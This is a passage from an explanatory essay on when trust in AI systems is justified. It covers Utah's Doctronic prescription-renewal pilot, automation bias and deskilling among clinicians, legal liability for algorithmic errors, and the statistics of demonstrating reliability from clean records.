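All the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the company needs good results to move to the next phase. They also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention that she had been dizzy, or misunderstood a question, the doctor would see nothing wrong and agree with the AI. Bean and colleagues found that a lot of information is lost at this step. To detect such losses, a doctor could interview some of the same patients separately, or compare their answers with their medical records.

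The state office wrote in its data sheet that it welcomed the AI's caution in a new system and was in no hurry to reduce it. Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. That would make the service more useful, but the results from the more cautious version would no longer be good evidence of how the service performs.

After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that nobody had reported a serious incident to it. When the AI and a doctor disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk as "minor-to-moderate" at worst. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have solid evidence of benefits because it had left most of those measurements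 to later phases. Since a doctor approved every prescription, this record is reassuring about the AI and its reviewers together but is much weaker evidence about the AI alone.

### The dispute over how doctors renew prescriptions

The state's medical licensing board learned of the programme only after it had started. On 20 April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter asking for the programme's immediate suspension. They argued that every renewal requires a clinical judgement about side effects, interactions, dose and whether the drug still works, and that patients who renew without that judgement may stay on outdated treatment for months or years (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026).

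The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) pointed out that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal and that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch. The doctor's review is a good reason not to stop phase 1, but it doesn't answer the board's objection to the later phases, in which a prescription reaches the pharmacy before any doctor has seen it.

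A memorandum of 6 May by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) addresses the board's argument more directly by considering whether Doctronic should have to obtain each patient's full medical record. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected, but a medical record can also show that her kidneys are failing, that her blood pressure has dropped too low or that a specialist has told her to stop taking the drug.

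The memorandum's main defence of the pilot is that ordinary renewals often rely on no more than this. In many practices a clinician works through a queue of requests without looking closely at each patient's recent results. Telehealth doctors renew prescriptions for people they have never met. In an emergency, Utah's pharmacists can supply up to 30 days of a drug, or the amount last dispensed, without the prescriber's permission. If the state required full records from Doctronic, it would hold the AI to a higher standard than several existing services.

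It is reasonable to compare AI renewals with ordinary ones, but there is little evidence to base the comparison on. The office acknowledges that there is little national data on how carefully doctors review renewals. It also admits that the other settings have advantages the AI lacks, such as a physical examination in an emergency department or a pharmacist who remembers the patient, and that a full record matters most in long-term illness. A direct test would be to have outside doctors review a mixture of ordinary and AI renewals, without knowing which were which, and count the mistakes in each.

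The office recommended a compromise in which Doctronic would encourage patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, and would record why any declined. A strict requirement would exclude many of the people the service could help most, since about 22% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider. The office also argued that records would add little safety because the list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But some drugs on the list still require more information. The same memorandum proposes that patients on certain blood thinners have current laboratory results on file, and that those on chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug, have a blood test within 30 days of the first renewal.

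Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, takes a middle position. Utah lists her as a member of its healthcare AI advisory group. In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), she argues that the pilot deserves "thoughtful analysis—not dismissal out of hand". Many patients struggle to reach or pay for a doctor, doctors aren't paid for renewing prescriptions by email, and many long-term prescriptions hardly change from year to year.

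According to Stanford Law School's summary of the article, Mello's concerns include the limited evidence from before the launch, the lack at that time of any plan for independent evaluation, and Doctronic's attempt to disclaim liability for errors. Another concern is that patients may miss check-ups, because doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring them in. For example, a woman who comes in about her blood-pressure pills may leave with a referral for an overdue mammogram. If the AI renews the pills instead, she loses that opportunity even when the renewal is correct, and a count of prescribing errors would not include the loss. Her doctor may not know about the renewal, because Doctronic does not alert the original prescriber, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). The company sends the renewal to Surescripts, where a connected practice can find it.

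Supporters point instead to the harm from missed medicines. The memorandum cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed, and Doctronic attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting prescriptions. Easier renewals could plausibly prevent some of these deaths. But people who use the service, like those who sign up for a robo-adviser, might have done as well without it, so showing that it reduces missed doses would require comparing them with similar patients elsewhere.

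### The pilot in late 2026

The state changed some of the details in response to critics. It removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills, from the list of drugs. It also set up a working group with the licensing board and, as Fierce Healthcare reports, began an independent review of the results. The slides for the board also mention outside validation of Doctronic's data and better access to medical records.

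The pilot was still in phase 1 seven months after the launch, although *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (ABC News, 2026) had reported in July that the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. The published results therefore do not show how the AI performs when it acts alone. The initial agreement ran until October 2026, and any continuation requires a new decision, according to the office's published answers. In November, *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (HealthDay, 2026) reported that Utah had kept the programme, but did not mention the terms of any extension.

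The FDA has not intervened in Doctronic's prescription renewals and has signalled that it does not plan to, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and would not tell reporters whether they had asked the FDA for permission. Some experts think the software is a medical device that needs FDA permission. The eye-screening device had to meet accuracy targets in a trial before doctors could use it, whereas the main evidence on Doctronic's AI is coming from patients who already use the service, with doctors' reviews as their protection.

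Mello has also warned of "scope creep", where approval for one narrow use soon leads to many others. By October, Utah had approved two more companies to renew prescriptions, one to plan physical therapy, and one, Nolla Health, to prescribe acne treatments to patients who have never had them. Nolla's AI has a broader task than Doctronic's because it chooses the treatment, but the eight creams and gels it chooses from can do much less harm than a blood thinner.

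The state has also set clearer standards for the newer pilots. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that Nolla's AI must agree with doctors at least 95% of the time, and miss no case that requires immediate referral, before doctors reduce their review. Legion Health, which renews psychiatric drugs, needs more than 98% agreement in its first phase and more than 99% in its second, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Doctronic's original agreement with the state required the company to report how often its AI agreed with doctors but set no minimum. Its 91% would fall short of the new standards, and even the more generous 97% would not meet Legion's.

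## Human supervision and legal liability as grounds for trust

Few patients in Utah's pilot of Doctronic's AI could judge whether it renews prescriptions safely. In the first phase they don't have to, because a doctor approves every renewal. A robo-adviser's client may know nothing about its software but expect compensation if the company breaks its legal duties. These safeguards justify trust only if the doctor catches mistakes or the company pays. Researchers have studied how well people catch algorithms' mistakes much more closely than whether companies pay compensation.

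### How supervisors respond to wrong advice

Automation bias is a human supervisor's tendency to accept a system's errors. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, where a clinician follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, from errors of omission, where a clinician fails to act because the system gave no prompt.

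In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested how radiologists respond to wrong suggestions. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each image came with a rating that an AI system had supposedly suggested. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

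| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures probably exaggerate the danger in a real clinic. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, points out that the researchers simulated the AI, that it was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. Diagnostic Imaging adds that the researchers did not compare these results with those of radiologists working without AI. Some of the 12 images may have been so hard to classify that the radiologists would have got them wrong anyway. But the AI's high error rate could also have made the radiologists more suspicious of it than they would be of a system that seldom fails.

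A newer experiment, described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, includes the missing comparison. Ten readers examined 60 cases without help and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. The tool had missed a cancer in 14 of the cases. The typical reader caught 71% of these cancers alone but only 39% with the tool. Eye-tracking cameras showed that readers looked at these images slightly less when the tool was on. Readers were better with the tool than without it at clearing the healthy women it had wrongly flagged. The test was small and deliberately included many of the tool's mistakes, so it can't show how often this happens in screening. It suggests that a supervisor may find it easier to reject a false alarm than to notice when the tool has missed something.

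Experience may protect readers more than Dratsch and colleagues found. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans. When the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 23% of scans as unremarkable, compared with 63% without the AI. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable with or without the AI. But each of these figures comes from only 30 readings.

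Training doctors to use AI does not remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), 44 doctors in Pakistan worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations if they wished. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning and the others 84.9%, a gap that was 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, it averaged about 28 points in each. The trial included no untrained doctors, so the course may have helped somewhat.

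People also tend to follow wrong advice from other people. Sánchez describes an experiment in which incorrect advice harmed doctors' accuracy about as much when it supposedly came from a human expert. Some evidence from real clinics is reassuring. In the randomised trial *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's report from those of doctors who had not, so the doctors were probably not just copying it. But this doesn't show whether they would have caught a serious mistake in the report.

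### Whether people and AI do better together

A supervisor who accepts some of a system's errors can still be useful if she corrects others. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured how well people and AI did alone and together. They report Hedges' *g*, which is nearly the same as the Cohen's *d* in the studies of algorithm aversion. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

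The result depended on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from the same research team, in which the AI was equally accurate:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
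| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task know when to overrule the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI when it is right. If so, human supervision works worst where the software is better than its supervisors, which is also where the case for using the software is strongest.

The comparison doesn't establish that hospitals should dismiss the supervisors, for three reasons. Measuring the combination of doctor and AI against "the better of the two" assumes that the hospital knows which is better, and with a new program it often doesn't. Chance also inflates the higher of two similar scores, which makes the combination look slightly worse than it is. Finally, an average treats all mistakes alike. A doctor who wrongly overrules the AI in ten trivial cases and prevents one fatal overdose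 has lowered the combination's accuracy but may well have done more good than harm.

The results might also have been out of date, since most of the experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, therefore repeated the review for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. In 420 papers, people again did better with AI than without it (0.53). In the 171 results that also covered the AI alone, the combination again did worse than the better of the two (−0.35). The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work, but the agreement with their earlier review is striking because the two reviews share almost no studies.

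Sánchez describes a trial that tested 50 doctors on difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors gained almost nothing from access to a model that outperformed them.

In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 review, a person received the AI's output and then made the final decision. Dividing the task between them may work better. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that combinations of people and AI did better when they did this, though other differences between the studies could explain the result. The Swedish breast-screening trial divided the work similarly. The software selected which images needed a second radiologist, and the radiologists decided which women to call back.

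### Whether supervisors keep their skills

A doctor who stops practising a skill because software does the work may also become worse at checking the software. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this loss of skill at four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021. The AI marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy to help doctors find and remove adenomas, a type of polyp that can turn into cancer. The clinics used it only on some days, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI before its introduction and after the doctors had got used to it.

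The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. When working without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The doctors' detection rate may have fallen for reasons other than lost skill. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists, and they performed almost twice as many of the examinations in the study as before. The doctors may have been more rushed or seen different patients. Even with the AI switched on, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a smaller share than before the AI was introduced, though this difference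 could be due to chance. Such software usually raises detection, so something besides the doctors' unaided skill may have changed. The number of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, did not fall.

A later trial in Norway found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they lost access to it. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of examinations in the three periods. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI. Without it, they kept none of that improvement once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, but they did no worse than at the start.

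The two studies may both be right. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas those in their own study had stopped, so the effect could be a temporary lapse in attention that ends when doctors stop using AI. The Norwegian trial also excluded polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, so if the Polish doctors were mainly missing small ones, the trial would not have detected the same problem. AI may even help doctors who are still learning. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that trainees who had learned with AI later performed better colonoscopies, but they studied only six doctors.

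In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may be redirecting their attention to tasks the software can't do, which isn't necessarily harmful. They recommend that clinics schedule regular practice with the AI off and measure performance separately with and without it. In a published reply, Budzyń and colleagues, who conducted the Polish study, described it as hypothesis-generating rather than definitive. The evidence so far justifies this monitoring, but it doesn't show that AI permanently erodes doctors' skills.

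### When a second check adds safety

How much a supervisor adds depends on how often she misses the same things as the software:

P(both miss) = P(software misses) × P(person misses | software misses)

Suppose a program misses 10% of cancers. If a radiologist reads the same images without seeing its output and misses 29% of those cancers, as the typical reader did in the eye-tracking experiment, the two together miss 2.9% of all cancers. If the absence of a warning from the program reassures her and she misses 61%, as happened when readers used the tool, the two together miss 6.1%. She still adds some safety, but assuming that her errors are independent of the program's would overstate how much.

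People and software can make the same error even when nobody is biased, because a faint tumour is hard for both to see. In *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, five radiology societies note that recent studies cast doubt on whether a radiologist and an AI will reliably catch each other's mistakes.

One remedy is for the supervisor to form her own view before seeing the AI's. In the Swedish screening trial, radiologists read each image before seeing the program's marks. Another remedy is to warn the supervisor when the AI seems unreliable. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 doctors, some of ChatGPT's recommendations again contained planted errors. Half of the doctors saw figures for ChatGPT's general accuracy and, for each recommendation, a traffic light based on ratings from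 three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. But the other models may be better at spotting planted errors than ChatGPT's own errors, because models with similar training can make the same mistakes.

The supervisor also needs enough time. In the eye-tracking experiment, readers took about 25 seconds over a case with no prompts from the AI and 34 seconds over a case with four or more, so frequent prompts can use up the time the AI was supposed to save. Citigroup's trader faced 711 warnings at once. Share-trading programs act too fast for anyone to approve each order, so people can only set limits beforehand or stop the program afterwards. Under Utah's plan for later patients, a doctor reviews only 5% of renewals, which is enough to estimate how often the AI errs, but the doctor will see only about one in twenty of its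 mistakes.

Finally, supervisors have to be able to disagree with the algorithm without much effort or risk. Sánchez suggests that AI helps in mammography and colonoscopy because a doctor can check a marked area at a glance, whereas checking a fluent diagnosis takes nearly as much thought as making one. This is a hypothesis, but it would explain why doctors gained so little from GPT-4. Disagreeing can also be risky, since a nurse who overrules a sepsis alert may have to justify the decision if the patient gets worse.

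Regulators often require a person to supervise an AI system, but a person who supervises every decision has little time for each. Breeden told central bankers that relying on a human in the loop for every action of an AI agent is "unlikely to be realistic" and that more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability may be necessary. The requirement is also easy to meet without real supervision, since, as Sánchez notes, a doctor can countersign a recommendation without examining it. Counting how often doctors overrule the AI would not show whether they examine its recommendations, because a rate near zero could mean either that they are inattentive or that the AI is very good. A better test would be to insert some cases with suggestions known to be wrong, as airports insert images of weapons into baggage scans, and count how many the supervisors catch.

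### Who pays when an algorithm fails

Legal liability can justify trust because it compensates victims and gives companies a reason to avoid mistakes. Compensation works better in finance than in medicine. An investor who loses $10,000 and gets it back with interest is about as well off as before, but no payment can restore a patient's sight. In medicine, therefore, liability is a good reason for trust mainly if it makes harm less likely.

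| What goes wrong | Who usually answers for it | What the victim generally has to show |
|---|---|---|
| A robo-adviser chooses an unsuitable portfolio | The advisory firm | The firm broke its duty to the client |
| A trading program sends mistaken orders | The firm that sent them | Little, because the trades bind the firm unless the exchange cancels them |
| A doctor follows a wrong suggestion | The doctor or the hospital | Care fell below the accepted standard and caused the harm |
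| A diagnostic device is defective | The manufacturer | The defect caused the harm |
| A general chatbot gives bad advice | Unsettled | Unsettled |

In the US, a registered investment adviser owes its clients a fiduciary duty, which means it must act in their interest and disclose its conflicts of interest. The duty is the same whether a person or a program picks the investments, and the Schwab settlement shows that regulators enforce it against robo-advisers. It does not cover every source of advice. Morga quotes the financial planner Bobbi Rebell: "There's no AI that is a fiduciary." Someone who follows a chatbot's financial advice usually bears any loss themselves.

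A broker has an even stronger incentive to be careful, because it has to honour the trades its software makes. Knight Capital lost more than $460 million this way. The risk of such a loss should have been enough to make the firm test its order-routing software, but it wasn't, so even very strict liability doesn't guarantee care. Liability is also of little use if the firm can't pay.

A doctor's position is less clear. According to Sánchez, negligence in law means departing from the customary standard of care, and there is no settled custom for using AI. A doctor may be liable for a misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation, or for ignoring available information after rejecting a correct one. Dratsch told RSNA, the radiologists' society that published the mammography study, that making people feel accountable for their decisions can reduce automation bias. But the same pressure could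 lead doctors to order unnecessary tests when the AI's output is ambiguous. Sánchez says nobody has tested whether it does.

These questions are only beginning to reach British regulators and courts. Patient Safety Learning (2026) reports that the General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, received eight complaints about doctors' use of AI in 2025 and six in the first half of 2026. It closed six of the 2025 complaints without a full investigation. Sánchez cites a September 2026 article reporting that the body that handles negligence claims against the National Health Service (NHS) in England has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part.

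The Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors against such claims, warned in June 2026 that doctors and the NHS could be held liable for errors made by AI tools unless the rules change (eWeek, *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors*). The society has an interest in limiting its members' liability, but it makes a good argument that they should not automatically pay for faults in a tool that someone else supplied. Liability prevents harm only if it falls on somebody who could have prevented it. A doctor who sees one patient at a time can't tell that a sepsis model misses two-thirds of cases, but the manufacturer could find out by testing it. If the doctor pays, the patient may still be compensated, but the manufacturer has less reason to improve the model.

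Patients in the US can also sue the manufacturer, but how the device reached the market affects their chances. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law blocks many state-law claims over devices with premarket approval, the FDA's strictest route. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had allowed claims over a device cleared through the 510(k) route, which 96% of AI authorisations have used. Clearance alone is therefore not a defence for most manufacturers of AI devices. The patient still has to prove that a defect caused the injury, and US courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product.

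### The European rules

The European Union has tried to make such claims easier. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into law. Software, including AI, counts as a product. An injured patient has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or that it caused the harm, courts can presume either one once the patient has shown that it is likely.

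The directive is much more useful to patients than to investors, because it covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data, but not purely financial losses. A patient may have a claim under it if diagnostic software misses a tumour, but investors have to rely on financial law if a robo-adviser puts their savings in the wrong funds.

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, tells companies what to do before anything goes wrong. Providers of high-risk systems must manage their data properly, make the systems robust, allow for human oversight and monitor performance after sale. Most AI medical devices count as high-risk, as does software that assesses whether people can repay loans. The act does not include robo-advice or algorithmic trading in its list of high-risk uses, but both have their own regulations.

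Most of these duties do not apply yet. Sánchez, who checked the official text in September 2026, reports that an amendment passed in July postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems on the act's own list of high-risk uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, including most medical devices. The older rules on medical devices still apply. The delay also affects compensation, because the liability directive tells courts to presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm in question. A patient can't use the AI Act's high-risk duties to establish that presumption until they take effect.

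### Where liability runs out

Liability works badly when each victim loses very little. The coding errors and undisclosed limits in Betterment's tax service cost more than 25,000 accounts about $4 million, or roughly $160 each. Hardly anyone would hire a lawyer to recover $160, even if they noticed the loss. In England, legal costs are 3.7 times the compensation in medical claims of £25,000 or less, according to the National Audit Office's *Costs of clinical negligence* (2025). The office adds that the vast majority of patient safety incidents never lead to a claim. A regulator or a class action can combine many small losses, but somebody has to discover them first. Collusion between trading programs, for example, would cost each saver too little to notice.

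Other harms are large but hard to trace. If a radiologist misses a woman's cancer after the AI has also missed it, she would usually have to show that the AI more likely than not made the difference to win compensation. In the eye-tracking experiment, readers missed about 61% of such cancers with the AI and 29% without it. If the AI never helped with these cases, it caused about 52% of the misses (32 out of 61). Her claim would barely meet the standard, and would fail if the AI's effect were slightly smaller. She would also need to know that the clinic had used AI, which many patients don't. The Black patients whom a biased algorithm ranked too low for extra help were even less likely to find out, because nothing visible happened to them.

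Companies can also try to disclaim responsibility in advance, as Doctronic has done in Utah, where the state has waived some licensing rules for it. *ChatGPT Health* (2026), by the law firm Clyde & Co, notes that OpenAI tells people not to use its health service in place of medical care, although many will turn to it first.

Such statements don't always protect a company. In the UK, for example, a business can't use its terms to exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. But a patient would still have to prove that the company owed her a duty of care and breached it, and the company could reply that she had left out a symptom or ignored the warning to see a doctor. The same question might also produce a better answer the next day, which makes it hard to show what was wrong with the software. Somebody who acts on a chatbot's advice at home therefore often has no competent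 person checking the answer and little prospect of compensation if it harms her. Any good reason she has to trust it must come from evidence of how often it is right.

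## How much evidence it takes to show that a system is reliable

If nobody checks a system's answers or is held responsible for its mistakes, people have good reason to rely on it only if it rarely makes serious ones. Companies often offer a clean record as evidence of this, but such a record usually proves less than it seems to, and a short calculation shows how much less.

### What a clean record proves

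Suppose a system fails in a fraction *p* of cases, and the cases are independent, so that a failure in one makes a failure in another neither more nor less likely. The system gets through one case without failing with probability 1 − p, and through *n* cases with probability (1 − p)^n. If *p* were high, a long clean run would be very unlikely. Statisticians commonly rule out any failure rate that would produce the run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out is the one for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so

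95% upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and statisticians call it the rule of three.

If an AI renewed 250 prescriptions without a harmful mistake, the upper limit on its rate of harmful mistakes would be 1.2%. (Utah's pilot uses the same number of renewals for its first phase, but this example is hypothetical.) The AI could be harming one patient in 84 and still have had a reasonable chance of this record. At that rate, a service with 100,000 renewals a year would harm about 1,200 people.

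| Cases without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8%, or 1 in 17 |
| 250 | 1.2%, or 1 in 84 |
| 1,000 | 0.3%, or 1 in 334 |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so a company that wants to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 would need about 47,000 cases instead of 30,000. The limit also depends on how many failures reviewers notice, and it doubles if they notice only half.

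The true failure rate may be lower than the upper limit, or even zero. But someone who starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely should, after 250 clean cases, give only about a 50% chance that the next 250 will also be clean.

People usually know something about a system before they test it. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 post on a mailing list for safety engineers, argues that a record of safe operation should be added to earlier evidence, since nobody would build a vehicle without taking precautions. Suppose a system is either good, failing once in 100,000 cases, or bad, failing once in 100. An engineer who has studied the design thinks there is a 10% chance that it is bad. After 250 cases without a failure, she should lower that to about 0.9%. A sceptic who started at 50% should lower it to about 7.5%. How much confidence the same record justifies therefore depends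 on how good the earlier evidence was. Good earlier evidence is easier to get for a short program with fixed rules than for a learned model.

### Failure rates too low to test

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked whether anyone could show that software meets the strictest safety requirements. They recalled in a 2011 article that the paper arose from a requirement that some critical systems have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing in any hour. By the rule of three, showing this by testing would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running a thousand copies at once would still take 340 years. They also considered other kinds of evidence, such as good engineering practice and the rate at which failures decline as developers fix faults. They concluded that combining these sources helps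 but still falls far short of showing that a system meets such a requirement.

The problem is milder for driverless cars. Roughly one person dies for every 100 million miles that Americans drive, so a driverless fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take almost 14 years to cover that distance. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, showing it would take more than 5 billion miles, during which over 40 people would die. Kalra and Paddock (2016) made similar calculations in *Driving to safety* and found distances ranging from hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles. They concluded that test-driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars go on sale.

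The reliability targets for most software in finance and medicine are easier to test. If a scan-reading program misses one tumour in ten, a few hundred cancers are enough to estimate its error rate, and a widely used program can handle 30,000 cases quickly. Reliability is harder to show when the failure that matters is rare, such as a fatal drug interaction or a market crash.

### Cases that resemble one another

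The rule of three assumes independent cases, but patients at one hospital share its scanners, its record system and its doctors' habits. If software misreads the images from one type of scanner, it may fail many times at one hospital and never at the next. Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size:

effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here *m* is the number of cases from each hospital, and *r* is the correlation between cases at the same hospital. This correlation is 0 if cases at the same hospital are no more alike than cases from different hospitals, and 1 if all the cases at a hospital turn out the same way.

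If 10,000 cases come from ten hospitals, *m* is 1,000. With an *r* of only 0.01, they count as about 910 independent cases, and a clean record would put the upper limit at 0.33% instead of 0.03%. More cases from the same hospitals would barely help, because the effective sample can't exceed 10/0.01, or 1,000. If the 10,000 cases came from 1,000 hospitals, ten from each, they would count as about 9,200. A company that wants to prove its software is reliable should therefore add more hospitals before adding more patients from the same ones.

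The formula was made for averages and is only a rough guide to records with no failures. Researchers also can't estimate *r* from such a record, because every hospital has the same result. They have to estimate it from similar software that did fail, such as the sepsis model whose accuracy varied widely between hospitals.

Trades made on the same day tend to face similar market conditions. A million trades over 250 calm days therefore provide at most 250 days' worth of evidence about how a program handles market conditions, and none about how it would handle an afternoon like that of the 2010 crash.

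Errors can also cluster across programs, which matters if a hospital buys a second program to catch the first one's mistakes. *Modelling software design diversity*, by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, reviews research on systems that combine separately built versions of the same software. It reports clear evidence that this improves reliability, but no agreement on how much. Suppose each of two programs fails once in 1,000 cases. If their failures were independent, both would fail on the same case once in a million. But if all the failures occur among the hardest 1% of cases, where each program has a 10% chance of failing, both fail once in 10,000 cases (1% × 10% × 10%). The second program still helps, but both fail together 100 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

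### Losses too rare to appear in the record

A hypothetical trading strategy earns $1 a day and has a 1-in-5,000 chance each day of losing $10,000. The rare loss costs $2 a day on average, so the strategy loses about $1 a day overall. Yet the chance of going 1,000 trading days, or about four years, without a loss is (1 − 1/5,000)^1,000, or 82%. A fund that sells other investors protection against a crash can produce results like these, because it collects a small payment on most days and rarely pays out a very large sum.

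For those four years the strategy would look better than almost any other, because its daily profit would never vary and its Sharpe ratio (return relative to volatility) would therefore be infinite. If 100 firms ran separate strategies of this kind, about 82 would have perfect records after 1,000 days. The other 18 might have closed, and an investor comparing the surviving firms would then see only perfect records.

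The strategy would break even if the chance of the big loss were 1 in 10,000 a day. To show from its record alone that the chance is lower than that, a fund would need 30,000 days without such a loss, or about 119 years of trading. An investor would do much better to find out what the fund owns and what it has promised to pay in a crash.

Medical averages can mislead in the same way. A chatbot that gives good advice in 99.9% of conversations is still unsafe if, in most of the remaining 0.1%, it mistakes a heart attack for indigestion.

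Testers can shorten the wait by creating dangerous cases on purpose. Suppose one patient in 1,000 takes a second drug that makes a renewal dangerous. A tester would have to wait for about 3 million renewals to see 3,000 such patients, but she could write 3,000 such cases herself. If the software handled them all correctly, its failure rate on them would probably be below 1 in 1,000, so this interaction would cause a failure in fewer than one renewal in a million. This assumes that the written cases are as difficult as real ones. The method also covers only the dangers that somebody has thought of. Nobody at Knight Capital, for example, thought to test a function that the firm had stopped using.

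### Capability and reliability

A system's capability is what it can do at its best, and its reliability is how consistently it does that, which includes stopping when it doesn't know the answer. Exam scores measure capability better than reliability, because most exams treat a wrong answer the same as a blank one. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, argued that such grading encourages developers to build models that always guess.

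The firm's own test of factual knowledge, described in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, penalises wrong answers but not refusals. Its questions cover fields including health, law and business. The firm also reports a "hallucination rate":

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate shows how often a model guesses wrongly when it can't give the right answer. In autumn 2026 it was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Yet Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Astra second in both overall ability and factual accuracy.

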